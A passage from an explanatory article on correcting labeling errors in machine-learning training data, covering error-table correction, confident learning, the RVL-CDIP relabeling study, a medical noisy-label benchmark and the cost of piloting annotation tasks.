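The correction helps even when the table is somewhat inaccurate. With 100 known A items, a measured error rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If the developer entered 12% in the table, the model would answer B above a true probability of 0.45, and with 28% it would do so above 0.55. Both thresholds are much closer to 0.5 than the uncorrected threshold of 0.375.

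*Detect and Correct* (2025) points out that even a perfect table has a drawback, because it changes how training treats correct labels. In the example, the loss treats every B label as possibly wrong, including those of real attacks. With plenty of data the averages are still correct, but with little data the model learns less from each correct label.

A single table is a bigger problem when the errors are concentrated in one kind of item. In the earlier example, annotators labeled 100 of 500 A comments as B, all of them among 125 sarcastic ones. The overall rate is still 20%, but a sarcastic A comment has an 80% chance of the label B. Applying the overall table gives

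p = (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75

so the model still calls all 125 of these comments attacks. A separate table for sarcasm, with an error rate of 80%, would give p = (0.8 − 0.8) / 0.2 = 0, which is correct. To make that table, the developer has to suspect that sarcasm is the problem and collect known answers for sarcastic comments. The estimates also have to be precise, because dividing by 0.2 makes any error in the measured share of B labels five times as large.

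### Confident learning

Checking labels against a model is a popular way to find errors without known answers. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes the best-known method, confident learning. It begins with cross-validation, in which the developer divides the data into parts and uses a model trained on the other parts to predict the classes of the items in each part. For each class, the method then calculates the model's average confidence in that class on items with that label. If the model's confidence that an item belongs to a different class is at least the average for that class, the method counts the item's label as a likely error. The developer can also use these counts to estimate the error table.

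Confident learning works well when labeling errors are random. Suppose annotators mislabel a random 100 of 500 A comments as B, and the model learns the resulting probabilities exactly. The model then gives every A comment an 80% probability of A, which is also its average confidence on comments labeled A. Confident learning uses that average as its threshold for A, and the 100 mislabeled comments meet it, so the method flags them all.

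In the sarcasm example, confident learning flags none of the mislabeled comments, because the model gives a sarcastic A comment only a 20% probability of A, far below the 95% average for comments labeled A. A simpler rule that flags every label the model disagrees with would do worse, because it would flag the 25 sarcastic A comments that annotators labeled correctly. *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026) notes that confident learning assumes errors depend only on the class, and this example violates that assumption.

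In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) checked by hand every page in a widely used collection of 400,000 scanned pages and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Many errors went in the same direction. Of the 3,878 pages they moved out of the "letter" category, 84% were memos. They report that models trained on the labels learned these mistakes and repeated them confidently, so confident learning, which uses a model's predictions to find label errors, could not establish the error rate.

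Larson and Leach's clearest example is a placeholder page with the words "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE", which appears 54 times in the test set and belongs in none of the 16 categories. All 45 classifiers they trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for every copy, including the 11 that had other labels. A method based on disagreement with these models could flag only those 11, and it would suggest relabeling them as advertisements.

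These labels came from a tobacco litigation archive, not from annotators with a known response bias. Larson and Leach also had to define the categories themselves, partly by following the more common usage in the collection, so some of the "errors" depend on their choices. But annotators who share a default answer would give similar items the same wrong label in much the same way.

### Evidence from human errors

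Researchers still test most correction methods on errors they added themselves. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) proposes a new way to estimate the error table and tests it on artificial errors. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) tests its own method on human labels, but compares it with table-based methods only on artificial errors.

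*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods on seven medical datasets, with both artificial and real label errors. The table shows accuracy at the end of training on images of colon tissue with artificial errors. In the last two columns, the wrong label depends on what the image looks like. T-Revision and VolMinNet estimate an error table. Co-teaching trains two networks, and each network learns from the examples whose labels the other rates as most plausible.

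| Method | 20% wrong, symmetric | 20% wrong, image-dependent | 50% wrong, image-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.0% | 86.0% | 56.5% |
| T-Revision | 85.3% | 87.1% | 53.1% |
| VolMinNet | 88.0% | 84.6% | 54.0% |
| Co-teaching | 89.6% | 90.5% | 86.5% |

The table-based methods gave little or no benefit when errors depended on the image. Co-teaching did much better, but the researchers gave it the share of wrong labels, which a developer rarely knows. On a set of skin images in which some classes were rare, it reached 73.1% accuracy with 20% of the labels wrong, against 80.0% for ordinary training. Early in training, it had discarded every correctly labeled example of two rare classes because they looked like mistakes.

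Even the image-dependent errors were unlike an annotator's default answer. The researchers drew each image's chance of being mislabeled at random, so a blurred image was no more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one. The image affected only which wrong label it was likely to get.

The ranking changed on the three datasets with real errors. The best average results came from two methods that make training less sensitive to wrong labels without estimating a table or discarding examples. Only some of these errors came from annotators. In one dataset, community health workers had graded photographs of the retina and experts later corrected the grades, but the chest X-ray labels came from a program. Ma and colleagues conclude that current methods handle real errors poorly, so good results on artificial noise are weak evidence that a method will remove response bias.

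### Correcting labels or redesigning the task

Annotators are needed because correct answers aren't available for every item, so Harvey and colleagues argue that fixing labels at scale means changing the annotation process and labeling the items again. Testing the process before labeling begins is usually cheaper than relabeling.

Survey researchers may spend weeks or months testing questions. According to Eckman and colleagues, they revise the wording until most people understand it the same way, then try the questionnaire on a small group to see how long people take and how often they answer "don't know". A labeling project could ask a few annotators to explain their answers aloud. A few such conversations would probably have exposed the misunderstanding about the BlackBerry table in the emissions experiment.

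Suppose a website wants labels for 100,000 comments, and laypeople charge 10 cents per comment and experts $2, as in the earlier example.

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Expert answers for 500 comments | $1,000 |
| Ten laypeople label those 500 comments in each of two task designs | $1,000 |
| One layperson labels each of the 100,000 comments | $10,000 |
| Experts relabel 20,000 unclear comments | $40,000 |

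A pilot covers the first two steps and costs $2,000. A developer who skips it and looks for bias afterward still needs the expert answers. If the errors are evenly spread, forward correction costs almost nothing more, and skipping the pilot has saved $1,000. If they are concentrated in unclear comments, the developer can pay experts $40,000 or spend $11,000 to test a better design and collect the labels again. If a pilot would prevent this concentrated bias, it is worth paying for when the chance of the bias is above about 1 in 11.

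The scanned pages show how much work late correction can take. Seven student volunteers spent about two years checking them. A sample of 16,000 pages had already given an error rate within a percentage point of the full count, so measuring the problem took about 4% of the work of fixing it. Models trained on the corrected labels gained 1.6 to 9.6 points in average accuracy per category on documents from other sources.

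A pilot would have caught some of the labeling errors, but not all of them. About 13% of the pages labeled "letter" were memos, which anyone checking a few hundred letters against a written definition would have noticed. But Larson and Leach kept revising their definitions over the two years as new borderline cases appeared. They noticed that press releases were split between "news article" and "presentation" only after reviewing many pages with each label.
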